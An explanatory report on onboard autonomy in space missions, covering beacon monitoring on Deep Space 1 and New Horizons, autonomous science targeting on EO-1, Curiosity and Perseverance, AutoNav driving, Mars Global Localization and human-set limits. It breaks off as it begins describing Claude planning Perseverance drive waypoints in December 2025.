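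The software overhaul that turned Remote Agent into an experiment left little time to test the beacon software, including the summarizer. Before launch, engineers checked only that the software did not interfere with other programs. After launch, they found problems that kept the summarizer from starting until they uploaded a new version in February 1999.

Several sensors triggered alarms within hours of the software's first run because the team had set many limits in physical units, while the spacecraft stored raw numbers. In March the team found a bug elsewhere in the flight software that turned readings between 128 and 255 into negative numbers. If a sensor's normal range included both 127 and 128, no pair of limits could work for it until the team changed the software.

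Later false alarms came from normal events. Temperatures fell as the spacecraft moved away from the Sun, and turns to take navigation pictures pushed readings outside their cruising range. The team extended the definition of a manoeuvre to cover those turns. The spacecraft's engineers had generally supplied the same limits for all activities, which wasted the summarizer's main advantage, its ability to apply different limits to each activity.

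In July 1999, DeCoste and colleagues declared the technology fully validated. The tests had shown that its parts worked, but nobody had yet relied on it to run the mission. The flight team did not use the summaries to judge the spacecraft's condition, and the project never enabled the software meant to send an urgent tone when fault protection met a fault it could not correct. That software was still off when a real fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode on 6 May, nine days after the last tone test.

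### Projected savings

For the extended mission, the project planned an eight-hour telemetry session and a four-hour status check each week. DeCoste and colleagues calculated that a 30-minute tone could replace the status check and that the project could skip every other telemetry session. This would cut antenna costs by more than 60 percent, from $29,198 to $10,950 per four weeks, not counting engineers' time.

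Skipping two telemetry sessions, and so collecting less telemetry, would account for 16 of the projected 30 antenna hours saved. Shorter status checks would account for the other 14.

Tones can also reduce risk if operators keep their usual telemetry sessions and add tones between them. With one telemetry session a week, Deep Space 1's ion engine could have stopped for days before anyone knew, and the mission had margin for only a few weeks of lost thrust. A midweek tone would have shortened that delay.

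### Faults that produce a nominal tone

In beacon monitoring, the system being monitored selects what to report. It sends a nominal tone when no reading has crossed a limit, which may be because the spacecraft is healthy or because nobody set a limit that would catch the fault. The tone is the same in both cases, so it gives operators no reason to download the data that would distinguish them. Remote Agent's deadlock might have escaped notice this way, since the ion engine ran past its planned stopping time on an otherwise healthy spacecraft.

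Swartwout and Kitts recognised the problem in *A Beacon Monitoring System* before Deep Space 1 flew. They were designing a beacon for SAPPHIRE, a small Stanford University satellite. They argue that people can make up for weak detection software when all the telemetry reaches the ground. With a beacon, the software has to catch complex, unanticipated faults without raising too many false alarms. A broken sensor can also hide a fault. Operators who have received only normal tones for months lose their familiarity with the spacecraft, so a sudden emergency may cause stress and poor decisions.

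Better limits help to some extent, but someone still has to think of them. SAPPHIRE's software could compare sensors with one another. The Sun could not light all of the spacecraft's solar panels at once, so full current from every panel indicated a fault even if each reading was normal by itself.

A more dependable safeguard is to schedule full downloads regardless of the tone. Under the Deep Space 1 plan, a fault with no limit set for it could stay hidden for about two weeks, until engineers next had a chance to see it in the telemetry. Snapshots make these downloads more useful because the summarizer records them even when it detects nothing. But they help only if operators download and read them, and pressure to cut costs can reduce both. DeCoste and colleagues note that planned missions to Europa and Pluto were expected to send down only about 5 percent of their engineering data.

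Designers can also add a trigger that does not depend on the summarizer. On SAPPHIRE, any computer reset automatically set the beacon to its emergency state, and only an operator's command could clear it. Measurements on Earth provide another independent check. During the Deep Space 1 tests, engineers noticed that the tones changed at slightly different times than predicted, which led them to find an error of 18 to 19 seconds in the conversion of spacecraft time, one that no onboard limit had revealed.

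Separating the beacon from fault protection can make its tones less accurate, as happened on Deep Space 1. Fault protection originally triggered the tones, but the software overhaul separated the two, and the beacon team had to write its own checks for the "interesting" and "important" tones. These checks were much cruder than the fault monitors, which could combine several readings before identifying a fault. The team advised future missions to integrate the beacon fully with fault protection. That would make the tones more accurate, but a fault that the monitors missed would then produce no warning from either system, so scheduled downloads would still be necessary.

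### New Horizons in hibernation

New Horizons, the NASA spacecraft that flew past Pluto in July 2015, has used beacon tones in routine operations since 2007. Its operators at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory put it into hibernation for long stretches of its cruise. During hibernation, most of its equipment is off and it spins at about five turns a minute. Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues explain in *The New Horizons Spacecraft* that this state rules out any onboard attitude control. Hibernation reduces wear on the equipment and frees the staff to plan the next flyby.

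During New Horizons' first hibernation, antennas on Earth checked for a tone twice a week, according to Lakdawalla (2007). Later the tone became weekly. Stern (2017), in *No Sleeping Back on Earth!*, describes seven possible tones, one "green" for good health and the others shades of "red". Each tone therefore carries at most 2.8 bits. Stern, who leads the mission, recalls only a handful of red tones in about 250 weeks of hibernation before Pluto. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, counts six red beacons and writes that the team recovered from all of them.

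New Horizons' fault software had about 170 predefined rules (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023, *The New Horizons Spacecraft*). A green tone gives little assurance against a fault that none of the rules covers. When the operators prepared for Pluto, they expected to need about four days to recover from a fault they had never seen, but that estimate likewise applied only to faults the onboard software could detect.

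A broad check can catch some faults that nobody foresaw. On 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, New Horizons was out of hibernation, and its main computer was compressing data while storing the command sequence for the encounter. The combined work overloaded the computer. The fault software had no rule about that combination of tasks, but it detected that the computer's "heartbeat", a regular signal that shows it is running, had stopped. It switched to the backup computer and put the spacecraft into safe mode. The team restored normal operations in time for the encounter sequence to start on schedule on 7 July.

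Hibernation suits such sparse reporting because little equipment is running and there is usually no deadline to miss. New Horizons began its longest hibernation on 7 August 2025, with fault protection software updated for operating farther from the Sun than its designers had intended (NASA, 2025). It woke on 23 June 2026 after 321 days, about 9.5 billion km from Earth, and NASA (2026) reports that every weekly tone was green. If the spacecraft still used seven tones, those 46 or so messages carried at most about 130 bits in total.

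Operators retrieved no data during those months. When NASA announced that the spacecraft was in good health, the team had not started downloading the health and safety data that could show whether any problems had occurred despite the green tones.

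## Satellites and rovers that choose what to observe

The summarizer on Deep Space 1 chose which engineering readings to keep. Other onboard software similarly chooses what to photograph or measure next and which scientific results to send to Earth. Engineers call this science autonomy. It is most useful when something interesting happens or comes into view too quickly for people on the ground to see it and respond.

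### The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment

Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) was a NASA satellite that photographed Earth from a height of 705 km. A radio signal covers that distance in about two thousandths of a second, but the satellite had only five to eight contacts a day with the ground, each lasting about ten minutes, so it was out of contact about 95 percent of the time. Operators also normally chose its targets one to two weeks in advance, so a flood or an eruption could be over before the satellite photographed it again.

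The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), a software package led by JPL, cut the response time from several days to several hours. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, describe how it could monitor a volcano such as Mount Etna:

1. The operators sent a list of targets as goals, and the onboard planner, CASPER, scheduled an image of Etna.
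2. The satellite's Hyperion camera recorded the scene in 220 wavelength bands.
3. ASE read 12 of those bands back from the recorder, because the processor was too slow to handle more. Six of them were for detecting clouds.
4. A detector counted the pixels that looked hot in the infrared and compared the total with the count from an earlier image.
5. If it found new activity, ASE kept the image and gave the planner a new goal, which was to photograph Etna again on a later pass. Otherwise it could discard the image and move on to another target.
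6. CASPER changed the plan to make room for the new image, and the satellite took it.

Other detectors looked for floods, melting ice and cloud. Most compared brightness in a few bands with fixed thresholds. This made them fast, but clouds or heavy smoke could make the flood detector fail.

Unlike Remote Agent, which built a complete plan and then carried it out, CASPER repaired its plan while carrying it out. If a new image and another activity together needed more power than the satellite had, CASPER recorded a conflict and tried fixes, such as moving or deleting one of the two, until no conflicts were left. It planned in detail only about six hours ahead, because a detailed plan for a whole week would have needed about 224 megabytes of memory and CASPER had 32.

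According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, operators had to upload the details of the follow-up image before ASE's detector ran, so ASE decided only whether to take it. The scientists wanted ASE to photograph an active site on each of the next five passes, but the predicted time of a pass two weeks away could be wrong by a couple of seconds, and a typical image took only eight seconds.

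### How the layers of ASE checked each other

ASE ran on top of the satellite's original flight software. CASPER made the plan, a program called SCL turned the plan into commands, and the flight software carried them out. Before sending each command, SCL checked that the equipment was in the right state and that the satellite had enough power, and it could block the command if either check failed. The flight software received SCL's commands the same way it received commands from the ground, and its fault protection could override either.

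Chien and colleagues show how this worked for two dangers:

| Who or what checks | Instrument left on until it overheats | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations staff | Confirm that an "off" command follows each "on" command soon enough | Confirm where the satellite points whenever the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans the "on" and "off" commands as a pair, within the time limit | Plans turns only for times when the covers are closed |
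| SCL | Switches the instrument off if it has been on too long | Blocks a turn if the covers are open |
| Flight software | Fault protection shuts the instrument down | Fault protection puts the satellite into safe mode if the open covers point near the Sun |

These checks were less independent than the table suggests. The engineers generated SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model of the satellite, so a mistake in the model could get past both programs. Modelling errors were the most common cause of ASE's anomalies. The engineers also left out several of SCL's checks on time-critical commands because the necessary readings did not arrive quickly enough. For those commands, SCL offered no more protection than an ordinary command sequence.

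ASE also recorded its decisions. Every few seconds it could store a packet of up to 248 bytes showing which conflict CASPER had worked on, how it had changed the plan, and which readings had differed from its predictions. Engineers could use these packets to repeat the decisions on a copy of the software on Earth if they could recreate the starting conditions. The packets had no room for the options CASPER had rejected. Longer log files contained those, but operators had to request the files, sometimes over several contacts.

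### Thirteen years of results from EO-1

Between January and May 2004, the team tested four abilities five times each: taking an image, sending it to Earth, selecting data by content, and choosing a follow-up image. NASA's account of the software includes an image of volcanic activity on Mount Erebus in Antarctica from 7 May 2004, the date of one of the follow-up tests.

ASE became EO-1's main operating system that November and remained so until the mission ended in 2017. In that time the satellite took more than 67,000 images and ASE issued about three million commands, according to NASA's *Autonomous Sciencecraft and Sensorweb*. That is about 45 commands per image. The planning software, part of which ran on the ground, controlled everything except manoeuvres and orbit burns.

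JPL counted about 25 anomalies in roughly the first 22 months, and the mission lost images in four of them. One early problem was that the camera received its commands several seconds late. The ground testbeds had no real instruments, so the delay appeared only in flight. The team corrected it by sending the commands earlier.

The yearly cost of running EO-1 fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and JPL attributes about half of that saving to ASE. JPL's claim that ASE increased the scientific return more than a hundredfold is much weaker. It rests on examples in which the satellite collected 97,350 megabytes of data on volcanoes, ice and floods and sent down 837, a ratio of 116 to 1. That ratio measures the reduction in data sent, which amounts to a hundredfold gain in science only if the other 99 percent was worthless and the mission could fill the freed capacity with equally good data.

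There is better evidence that EO-1 observed the right places. Alerts from other satellites and ground instruments also triggered EO-1 images automatically. More than 35 percent of the volcano images taken in response showed active heat, over 100 times the rate for MODIS, a satellite sensor that is always on.

### How AEGIS picks a rock

AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) is JPL software that chooses rocks for a Mars rover to examine. The Opportunity rover received it in 2009 and used it to aim a camera. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has used it routinely since May 2016 to aim ChemCam, an instrument that fires a laser at rock up to 7 metres away and identifies chemical elements from the light of the resulting plasma.

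*Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) explains that AEGIS uses the hours Curiosity often has left after measuring some rocks and driving to a new place. Pictures of the new place reach Earth only shortly before the team starts planning the next day, so nobody can choose a rock there in time. Without AEGIS, the team could only make observations that needed no careful aim, such as panoramas, or fire the laser at a spot nobody had seen.

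With AEGIS, the rover works through these steps after a drive:

1. The navigation camera takes a picture of the surroundings.
2. A program called Rockster looks for sharp edges and joins them into closed outlines. Each outline is a possible target.
3. AEGIS measures the size, shape and brightness of each target, and uses the camera's stereo view to work out its distance.
4. It removes targets that do not qualify, such as rocks that are too small or more than 7 metres away.
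5. It ranks the remaining targets by how closely they match a "scene profile", a group of settings that describes what the scientists want.
6. It points ChemCam at the best match, and the laser fires.

JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars* (2016) gives an example from 14 July 2016, when Curiosity had just driven 13 metres. The scientists had set the profile to prefer pale, exposed bedrock over darker rocks, which were usually loose in that area. AEGIS chose a pale patch 5.6 cm across, and the laser hit nine points on it. This took less than half an hour from the first picture.

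The scientists write the profile and can change it for every run. They and the operators decide whether and when AEGIS runs that day and what kind of measurement it makes. A nine-point grid, for example, limits how much the laser fires. AEGIS decides which of the rocks in view to measure and exactly where to aim. The rover stays still throughout.

### Correcting the aim at small targets

In its second mode, AEGIS adjusts the aim at a target that people have already chosen. Some of the most interesting features in Gale Crater, where Curiosity landed, are mineral veins less than 5 millimetres wide. The rover's mast can be off by a few milliradians (thousandths of a radian). To find the size of the miss, multiply the angle by the distance:

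0.003 radians × 3 metres = 9 millimetres

A pointing error of 3 milliradians, or less than a fifth of a degree, would miss a 5-millimetre vein from 3 metres away. ChemCam's telescopic camera therefore takes a close-up first, and AEGIS finds the vein in the picture and corrects the aim before the laser fires. This takes extra time, so the team uses it only for targets small enough to miss. Francis and Estlin report that the correction had improved the aim in every run up to March 2018. Without it, a miss would delay the measurement by at least a day, and the team would lose the chance to measure the vein if the rover drove away first.

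### The 2017 evaluation on Curiosity

Francis, Estlin and colleagues evaluated AEGIS, the software that picks targets for Curiosity's ChemCam instrument, in *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017). Curiosity had used it 54 times in about 11 months. Over the last 2.5 km of driving, through terrain new to the rover, they measured how often AEGIS picked the material that the scientists most wanted. Yirka (2017), in *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously*, reports that it did so more than 93 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent expected without intelligent targeting. Every observation also produced usable chemical data.

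If all 54 uses had been of this kind, AEGIS would have hit the desired material about 50 times, compared with about 13 for untargeted shots. The difference is large, even for a few dozen cases in one crater.

A choice counted as correct if AEGIS picked outcrop, the desired material. The 24 percent is an estimate of the result without intelligent targeting. The study did not compare AEGIS with a geologist looking at the same picture, who would probably recognise outcrop nearly every time. But no geologist has the picture in the hours after a drive, so untargeted shots are a fair comparison for that period.

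The main weakness of the evaluation is that it measured how well AEGIS followed the profile, not whether the profile described the most valuable rock. If the profile specified pale outcrop, choosing a slab of it over a nearby meteorite would count as a success, and choosing the meteorite would count as a mistake, even if the science team preferred the meteorite. Rockster may also fail to outline features without sharp edges, such as a gradual change of colour across the bedrock.

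AEGIS can still produce surprises, because it chooses rocks by appearance and ChemCam then measures their chemistry. Solar Daily mentions a target with an unusually high amount of chlorine. When AEGIS targets have shown interesting chemistry, the team has often followed up the next day. People also see the navigation picture eventually, so they can still find an odd rock that AEGIS passed over if they look before the rover moves on.

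AEGIS clearly increased the amount of data. Yirka reports that ChemCam targeting rose 28 percent, from 256 to 327 per day. He gives no unit, but the figures are far too high to be rocks and are probably laser shots. According to *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* (2017), the team was using AEGIS after almost every drive when the rover had enough power. By March 2018, AEGIS had selected more than 130 targets.

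### AEGIS and adaptive sampling on Perseverance

Perseverance, which landed in 2021, also has AEGIS. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* describes how AEGIS uses wide-angle pictures to select targets for SuperCam, the successor to ChemCam. SuperCam adds two ways of identifying minerals, so a good choice of rock yields more information than it did on Curiosity. However, the 93 percent figure comes from one rover in one crater and may not hold for another rover or crater.

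Perseverance can also choose which points on a rock to examine for longer, using PIXL, an X-ray instrument on its arm. PIXL scans a patch about the size of a fingernail, measuring which elements are present at one tiny point at a time. In adaptive sampling, software checks each measurement during the scan against rules scientists wrote beforehand. If a point has the composition they are looking for, PIXL stays there longer to get a clearer reading, then continues the scan.

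Without adaptive sampling, scientists who saw a faint hint of an interesting mineral in the data would have to request another scan, and by then the arm might have moved or the rover might have left. Taking a long measurement at every point would also work, but with thousands of points it would take far too long. Some underwater vehicles also use adaptive sampling, but they change their route as well as their measurements.

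### Dynamic targeting in 2025

EO-1 had to take an image before it could check for clouds. The check saved downlink, but the satellite had already spent time and power on the cloudy image. With dynamic targeting, a satellite looks at the ground ahead, analyses the view, and decides where to point its camera before it arrives.

JPL first tested this in orbit in mid-July 2025, on a commercial satellite the size of a briefcase called CogniSAT-6. The satellite had no forward-looking camera, so it had to tilt its only camera forward and then back again. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, describe the procedure:

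1. The satellite tilts 40 to 50 degrees forward and photographs the ground about 500 km ahead.
2. While it tilts back, a neural network marks the cloudy parts of the picture.
3. The software compares different strips of the scene and selects the one with the least cloud.
4. It looks up the angle for that strip in a table that engineers calculated on the ground.
5. The satellite rolls to that angle and takes the picture as it passes over.

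The satellite has 60 to 90 seconds for all of this, depending on how far ahead it looks. A steeper tilt gives it more time but distorts the picture and gives the clouds longer to move. Earth's rotation also moves the ground at the equator about 465 metres per second, or 42 km in 90 seconds, so the engineers calculated a correction in advance.

Another problem in flight was that the colour bands did not line up at such a steep angle, because the camera reads them one after another. The team switched to a cloud detector that needs only one band.

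JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes a cloud-avoidance test as the first time a satellite had looked ahead, analysed the view with onboard AI and decided where to point an instrument. GOSAT-2, a Japanese satellite that measures greenhouse gases, already used a camera to avoid clouds, and *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) credits that method with increasing the satellite's scientific return by 80 percent.

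JPL described cloud avoidance as proven after the July test. The flight report by Chien and colleagues covers tests up to September and shows that the procedure works in orbit, but it does not say how many cloudy images the procedure avoided or how many clear scenes it missed. The GOSAT-2 result is therefore better evidence of the benefit. JPL planned to look for storms next, and then for fires and eruptions. These targets are harder because they are rare, so a detector with even a low false-alarm rate could spend most of its time on false alarms.

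### Longer warning and plain-language requests in 2026

Ninety seconds is too short for some choices, such as saving power for a storm farther along the orbit. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (2026) proposes adding data from weather satellites that stay above one point on the equator and view a large part of the globe. The study tested the idea on four versions of the planning problem, covering cloud avoidance and storm finding, but did not test it in flight.

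Another JPL test in 2026, on the satellite YAM-9, changed how people tell a satellite what to look for (Nield, 2026, *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*; 24tv.ua, *Спутник впервые самостоятельно определил, что он видит из космоса*). An operator can type a request such as "find all the large railway hubs in this country". The software, NAVI-Orbital, runs Gemma 3, a small Google AI model that handles both text and images.

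NAVI-Orbital had run only twice in orbit. In ground tests, it correctly classified 88.2 percent of 7,960 satellite images. The tests required it to identify what was in an image, which is easier than deciding where to point the camera.

Its developers see an advantage in not needing new software for each new request. On earlier satellites, engineers had to write, test and upload a program before the satellite could recognise a new kind of object. This was slow, but engineers also learned from the testing how often the program would be wrong. An operator who types a new request doesn't know how often the satellite will be wrong, and the 88.2 percent average may not apply to railway hubs.

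JPL also wants satellites to direct each other. For example, one satellite would detect a fire and assign another to photograph it without involving the ground. A false alarm would then use up time on both satellites. Loft Orbital, which hosts the software, announced demonstrations starting in June 2026, with more satellites to follow in 2027 and 2028.

### Why a wrong choice costs little

If AEGIS picks a dull rock, the rover loses some power and part of an afternoon that it could not have used for targeted measurements anyway. The rover is unharmed, and scientists can choose a better rock the next morning. If PIXL stays too long on the wrong point, the scan takes slightly longer. An unnecessary EO-1 image replaced one that would have sold for $1,000 to $2,000, on a mission that cost more than $100 million.

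Mistakes do little harm because engineers ruled out the dangerous ones separately. ChemCam's laser could damage the rover, and sunlight focused through its telescope could damage the instrument. AEGIS therefore rejects any target on or near the rover, or too close to the direction of the Sun, however well it matches the profile. Dynamic targeting can only choose an angle from the engineers' table. ASE ran on the processor of EO-1's data recorder rather than the main computer, and during the early tests operators could restart that processor with its original software.

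The AEGIS team also extended the software's authority gradually. Engineers first tested it, including the checks that protect the rover and the telescope, on a full-size copy of Curiosity on Earth. After installing it on Mars in October 2015, they let it process images and choose targets, then gave it more control over the steps that followed over several months. They waited until the end of these trials, in February 2016, to let it point ChemCam and fire the laser as it would in normal use.

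Deleting data is irreversible, and a wrongly deleted image leaves no evidence on Earth that the detector made a mistake. During the 2004 tests, the EO-1 team replaced the delete command with a dummy so that it could download every image and check the cloud detector's decisions. A mission that does delete images can still check some of its software's decisions by downloading a small random sample of the images marked for deletion.

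## How Perseverance drives and when it stops to ask

A poor choice of rock by AEGIS does a rover no harm, but a bad choice of path can end its mission. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into soft sand and never got out. Even so, Perseverance chooses most of its own path across Mars. People set the destination and a series of waypoints, and the rover's self-driving system, AutoNav, finds a way between them. (It is unrelated to the Deep Space 1 program of the same name.)

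### From stereo images to a path

AutoNav's path-planning software, ENav, repeats these steps as the rover moves:

1. Two cameras on the mast photograph the ground ahead from slightly different positions. The software calculates how far away each point is from the difference between the pictures.
2. It turns the distances into a height map, a grid that records the height of the ground in each square.
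3. ENav considers about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover, and ranks them by factors such as travel time and roughness.
4. Starting at the top of the ranking, a program called ACE (Approximate Clearance Evaluation) estimates the rover's tilt, its suspension angles and the gap between its body and the ground along each path. It rejects a path if any of these values falls outside limits that engineers set.
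5. ENav chooses the best path that passed, and the rover follows it while the software works on the next one.

ACE takes up most of the computing time, so ENav runs it on only a handful of paths, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). ENav may therefore miss a better path that is ranked lower, as *MLNav* (2022) points out. Missing one makes the drive slower but no less safe, because ENav never chooses a path that ACE has not checked. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) proposes using a neural network to improve the ranking and keeping ACE as the final check, so a mistake by the network would mainly waste time.

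Earlier rovers used a cruder check. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) explains that those rovers' software gave each spot the worst rating found within a rover's diameter. One rock could block a wide area, even if the rover could have driven over it with room to spare.

Those rovers also had to stop while they planned. Curiosity paused for about two minutes per step (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023, *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*). Perseverance has a second computer for processing images and usually does not need to pause.

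### How much of the driving AutoNav does

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma et al., 2026) reports that Perseverance had done over 90 percent of its driving autonomously by December 2025. But according to the paper's breakdown of the distance, AutoNav chose the path for only 31.9 of 42.3 km, or 75 percent. For another 23 percent, the rover followed a path that people had sent.

The two figures probably differ because the higher one includes stretches where AutoNav assessed the ground but people chose the path. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) likewise says that AutoNav "evaluated" 88 percent of the first 17.7 km. Even 75 percent is far more than the share Curiosity drove autonomously, which was about 6 percent.

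The rover's longest drive in one Martian day, or sol, was 411.7 metres on 19 June 2025, and AutoNav chose the path for 403 of those metres. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* puts the rover's total distance at 45.22 km on 11 October 2026, which broke Opportunity's off-world driving record of 45.16 km.

Perseverance's longest drive without human review was 699.9 metres over three sols in April 2022. Each day, the planners had to send new commands before they knew where the previous drive had ended, so they sent the earlier waypoints again with new ones added at the end. The rover used a stored counter to continue from the leg it had reached.

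### The limits people set

| Limit | Purpose | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep-out zone | Keeps the rover away from hazards that AutoNav may not recognise, such as sand | AutoNav plans a way around the zone, or stops if there is none |
| Maximum tilt | Keeps the rover off slopes that are too steep | AutoNav rejects the path |
| Maximum slip | Keeps the wheels from digging in | The drive stops |
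| Drive time | Leaves time for communication and avoids cold motors and low sun | The drive ends for the day |

Keep-out zones are necessary because AutoNav evaluates the ground by its shape. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) notes that a height map does not capture how much the wheels will slip or how soft the soil is. Flat sand can therefore look like an easy route.

The tilt limit was 16 degrees when Perseverance landed. Engineers had based it on the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand. The limit caused few problems on the crater floor, but in spring 2024 the rover reached steeper, rockier ground and could not use AutoNav for two months. Engineers ran simulations to check that a higher limit would not harm overall performance, then raised it. Perseverance later became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes of more than 20 degrees with autonomous navigation.

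To measure slip, the rover compares how far its wheels have rolled with how far it has moved:

slip = 1 − (distance moved / distance rolled)

At one sandy site, slip exceeded 94 percent, so the rover moved less than 6 centimetres for every metre its wheels rolled. The science team gave up on that site and chose other targets.

The rover measures how far it has moved by visual odometry, tracking features on the ground from one picture to the next. This fails when there is nothing distinctive to track. In late 2024, a 75-metre stretch of bland ground caused 34 failures, 42 percent of the mission's total up to December 2025. Two drives there stopped early. For the third, the planners turned off the usual response to these failures and required one successful measurement every 20 metres.

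Relaxing the rule was reasonable because the ground was firm and the rover's design allowed it to free itself even after its wheels had turned through 20 metres without progress. AutoNav could not have made this exception, which required knowledge of the soil and the rover's mechanical design.

A drive normally ends when its time runs out. During a month-long push to reach an ancient river delta in 2022, 22 of the 24 drives continued until then. A software reset interrupted one of the remaining two, and growing uncertainty about the rover's position stopped the other. After each drive, an analyst normally reviews the data for faults and nearby hazards and gives a "go" or "no-go" for the next one.

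### Why position error stops a drive

Small errors in visual odometry add up, and NASA says the rover's estimate of its position can be off by up to 35 metres on long drives. This matters little for rocks the cameras can see, because AutoNav measures where they are relative to the rover. But people draw keep-out zones on a map made from orbit, and the rover can avoid those zones only if it knows where it is on that map.

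AutoNav therefore keeps an estimate of its possible position error and leaves that much extra room around each zone. If a corridor of width w runs between two zones and the uncertainty is u, the space left for the rover is

w − 2u

Uncertainty about the rover's position narrows the corridor it can use, even when the terrain is the same. If the corridor is 20 metres wide, an uncertainty of 1.5 metres on each side leaves 17 metres to drive in, and an uncertainty of 10 metres leaves none.

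This happened on sol 385, the last day of a three-sol weekend plan. The route passed between two craters, and people had drawn keep-out zones to stop the rover from entering either one. After the rover had driven about 470 metres over the three sols, the uncertainty in its position was so large that AutoNav could not find a path guaranteed to stay out of both zones, so the rover stopped, as the planners had expected.

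The rover then needed help from Earth. Normally it sends a panorama, specialists match it to orbital images, and the team sends back the corrected position with the next plan. This can take a day or more. The rover may have been in no danger when it stopped, because the rule depends on how large the position error could be, which may be much larger than the actual error.

### Mars Global Localization

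Mars Global Localization lets the rover do this matching itself. Perseverance used a related method, terrain-relative navigation, during its landing. Nash, Verma and colleagues, in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, describe the steps on the ground:

1. The rover finds the Sun in the sky to correct its heading.
2. It takes five pairs of stereo pictures that together show the ground all around it.
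3. The software converts them into a view from above, with a matching height map.
4. It slides this view across the stored orbital map and looks for the position where brightness and height match best.
5. If the result passes a series of checks, the rover updates its position and reduces its uncertainty.

NASA says the matching takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. Sending the pictures and data to the processor takes about another 30 minutes, though the rover can do other work meanwhile. The 25 centimetres is the most common error. In a test on 264 earlier panoramas, 99 percent of the results were within 93 centimetres of the positions human specialists had found.

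The rover first used the system in regular operations on 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. The software moved the estimated position by 1.27 metres and cut the uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5. In a 20-metre corridor, the smaller uncertainty would increase the usable width from 3.2 metres to 17. The correction was less than a sixth of the earlier uncertainty, so in this case the rover had been leaving far more room than it needed.

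A second run succeeded on 16 February. Two runs, after drives of 159 and 36 metres, do not demonstrate NASA's claim that Perseverance can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth. The system removes the accumulated position error, but the rover still needs an orbital map of the area and people to mark the sand, and it still has to stop for the day. Universe Today quotes Maimone as saying that the next goal is to overcome camera glare, which forces the rover to park by mid-afternoon when it drives towards the Sun.

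### Checking a processor that makes memory errors

Perseverance's main computers resist radiation but are slow, so the team did the matching on a commercial phone processor that had handled communication with the Ingenuity helicopter. Maimone and colleagues report that this processor is more than 20 times as fast as the main computers. However, it has no protection against radiation, and its memory does not correct errors.

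In January 2025 the rover ran the program twice on the same pictures, as a trial that could not change its position. The results differed by one millimetre, which was far too small to affect driving, but the rover rejected them because the rule required identical results.

To find the cause, the team wrote patterns into the processor's memory and read them back. Some memory cells changed from 1 to 0 within seconds, probably because of radiation damage. Later tests found more of these cells, at least 46 in all.

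The team now uses several safeguards:

- A small program occupies the damaged parts of the memory so that the matching software cannot use them.
- Checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, show whether a picture or map has changed.
- The processor runs the whole calculation at least twice.
- A radiation-hardened main computer compares the results and accepts them only if the positions and uncertainties agree within 10 centimetres. It also checks the confidence of the match and the size of the correction.

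New weak bits kept appearing, so the 10-centimetre tolerance replaced the requirement for identical results. This compromise is sensible because 10 centimetres is small compared with the 1.5 metres of uncertainty left after the February run.

Running the program twice helps against random memory errors, but it would not reveal a mistake in the orbital map, because both runs use the same map. The checks on confidence and the size of the correction partly protect against such errors.

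Perseverance needed the safeguards on 2 February. The first attempt failed because a picture's checksum did not match. The next two attempts gave identical results, which the main computer accepted.

### The onboard activity planner

Driving is only one of the rover's daily activities, and each takes energy. The rover uses more power when awake than it generates, so it sleeps during the day to recharge. It also has to heat its motors and some instruments before using them. People on Earth cannot predict exactly how cold it will be or how long each task will take, so they used to schedule extra time and heating, much of which was wasted.

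Since October 2023, an onboard planner has adjusted Perseverance's schedule during the day. It reschedules when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, when one ends early or late, and at regular intervals (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). If the day is warmer than expected, for example, the planner can start heating an instrument later, or move a measurement earlier if the heating finishes early.

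Perseverance's planner places activities one by one and, unlike Remote Agent's, never backtracks to move one it has already placed. This may produce a less efficient schedule, but it let engineers prove that the planner always finishes.

People still choose the activities and set limits on when they run. The planner must respect deadlines and can move an activity only if people have marked it as flexible. It can add the heating and waking time an activity needs, but it does not choose new scientific work. People can also list optional activities for the planner to run if enough energy is left.

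A tighter schedule leaves less room for delays. If picture-taking runs late, a drive planned after it could miss its latest start time. The team prevents this by setting a cutoff for the pictures, which are less important than the drive.

By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols and made about 16 schedules per sol. No fault had forced the team to return to the old method. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 percent of the optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7 percent to the rover's other activities. That 7.7 percent is a more useful measure of the benefit than the assessment of Chien, who helped develop the planner and calls it "overwhelmingly successful".

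### The routes Claude planned in December 2025

AutoNav and the activity planner make decisions on Mars, and people learn of them afterwards. Anthropic's Claude ran on Earth when it planned waypoints for two Perseverance drives in December 2025, one of 210 metres on 8 December and one of 246 metres on 10 December.

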